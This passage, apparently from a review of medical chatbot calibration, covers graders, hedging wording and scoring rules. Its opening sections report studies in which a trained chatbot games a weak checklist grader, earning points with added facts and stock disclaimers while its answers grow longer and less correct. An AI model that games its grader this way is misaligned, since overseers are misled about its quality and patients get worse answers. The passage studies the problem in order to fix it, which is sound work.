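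A chatbot can also learn to satisfy a checklist without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, using either a weak AI grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) to score its answers against automatically generated checklists. Three leading models then checked the points the chatbot had newly earned. The share of new points that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

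In about a sixth of the wrongly awarded points, the answer contained the main claim but lacked a required reason, contrast or qualifier. A grader that makes this mistake with hedges would credit "saffron tea may help your mood" even if the criterion also required a warning that the tea isn't enough on its own. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which graders kept awarding points after the researchers had deleted the required information from the answer.

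A better grader solved only part of the problem. The three leading models picked the trained chatbot's answers over the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but picked the original model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, the trained chatbot gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

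The checklists probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight went to things that an answer should include, and under 9% to errors or things it should avoid. The chatbot could therefore earn points by adding facts and stock disclaimers, and its answers became longer and contained more incorrect claims. HealthBench's physician-written criteria are less lopsided, with 76% of the weight on things to include and 22% on things to avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether changing the balance would help, and AI models made all the final judgments. Still, a chatbot could easily satisfy a criterion such as "mentions uncertainty" by adding a disclaimer. It would be safer to require that answers state the specific doubt and the reason for it, and to deduct points for unsupported certainty.

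### Writing a hedge that patients can use

Even a well-calibrated chatbot has to put its confidence into words. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to adjust that wording after the chatbot has answered, without changing the reward model. The method estimates how confident the answer will seem to readers, corrects that estimate using past answers known to be right or wrong, and looks up hedging phrases that match the corrected confidence. Another language model then rewrites the answer with those phrases. If an answer sounds 90% sure but similar ones are right only 60% of the time, the rewrite should make it sound about 60% sure.

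The method represents each phrase as a range of probabilities, because one reader may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 85%. Across three general question sets, it reduced calibration error by up to 58%. But AI models stood in for the readers, so the results don't show how patients would understand the rewritten answers. The method also doesn't explain why the answer is doubtful or what the patient should do.

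A hedge with those details might read: "Stress is a common cause of a headache like this, but I can't tell whether painkillers are adding to it, because you haven't said how often you take them. How many days have you taken them this week?" The doubt applies to one claim, so the patient has no reason to distrust the rest of the answer. The hedge also identifies a missing fact that the patient can supply, then asks for it. When no question can settle the doubt, the answer can offer safety-netting, which means telling the patient what symptoms or changes should prompt them to seek care.

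Evidence on linking doubt to particular claims is mixed. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, showing an uncertainty percentage for each reasoning step reduced checking without improving accuracy. But participants directed their remaining checks better, searching the web on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. Among participants who saw no uncertainty information, the difference was not significant. Participants who saw shaded words were divided, and some used the shading to decide what to check.

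The U-Lens tool, which also explained each concern and suggested an action, had more promising results, but it wasn't tested on health questions. Neither study tested health answers with hedges that combined a specific claim, a reason and a next step, so the case for that design rests partly on how patients respond to doctors who explain their doubts.

### Lost users, alarm and blanket hedging

A company may lose users if its model hedges honestly, as Kim's experiment suggests, so a developer who releases whichever version users rate highest could undo the calibration training. To prevent this, the developer could compare user ratings only among versions that pass a calibration test. Hedges that are specific and suggest a next step might also put off fewer people than a bare "I'm not sure", but that needs testing.

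Hedges can also alarm people needlessly. In the video experiment, the more uncertain doctor left viewers more worried. A chatbot that mentions a brain tumour in every answer about headaches could frighten many people who don't have one. It can limit that fear by saying how unlikely a tumour is and which symptoms would make it more likely. Leaving the tumour out would avoid the fear but could delay care for someone who has those symptoms.

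False reassurance and false alarm differ in how much harm they do, and a scoring rule can reflect this. The Brier score penalizes overstating confidence by 20 percentage points as much as understating it by 20. Tan and colleagues also tested a rule that gives $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence. When the true chance of being right is 70%, stating 70% still gives the highest average score. But stating 90% lowers that average by 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by only 0.05. A model that can't judge its chances exactly would therefore tend to understate its confidence.

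In theory, a model cannot game this rule, but the rule sometimes made training less effective. On one set of maths problems, the model got 53% of easy questions right when it was rewarded only for right answers, but 33% when it was trained with this rule. The rule would also penalise overconfidence that a tumour is present as heavily as overconfidence that it is absent, so a medical version would need to account for which mistake is more dangerous.

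Hedging every answer equally is a different failure, and a scoring rule can discourage it. Suppose a chatbot has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 health questions and a 30% chance on each of another 40, so it expects to get 66 right overall. If it says "66% sure" every time, its average Brier score (lower is better) is 0.66 × 0.34, or about 0.22. If it says 90% for the first group and 30% for the second, the score falls to 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21, or about 0.14. Calibration error would be zero in both cases, so measuring it wouldn't reveal this failure.
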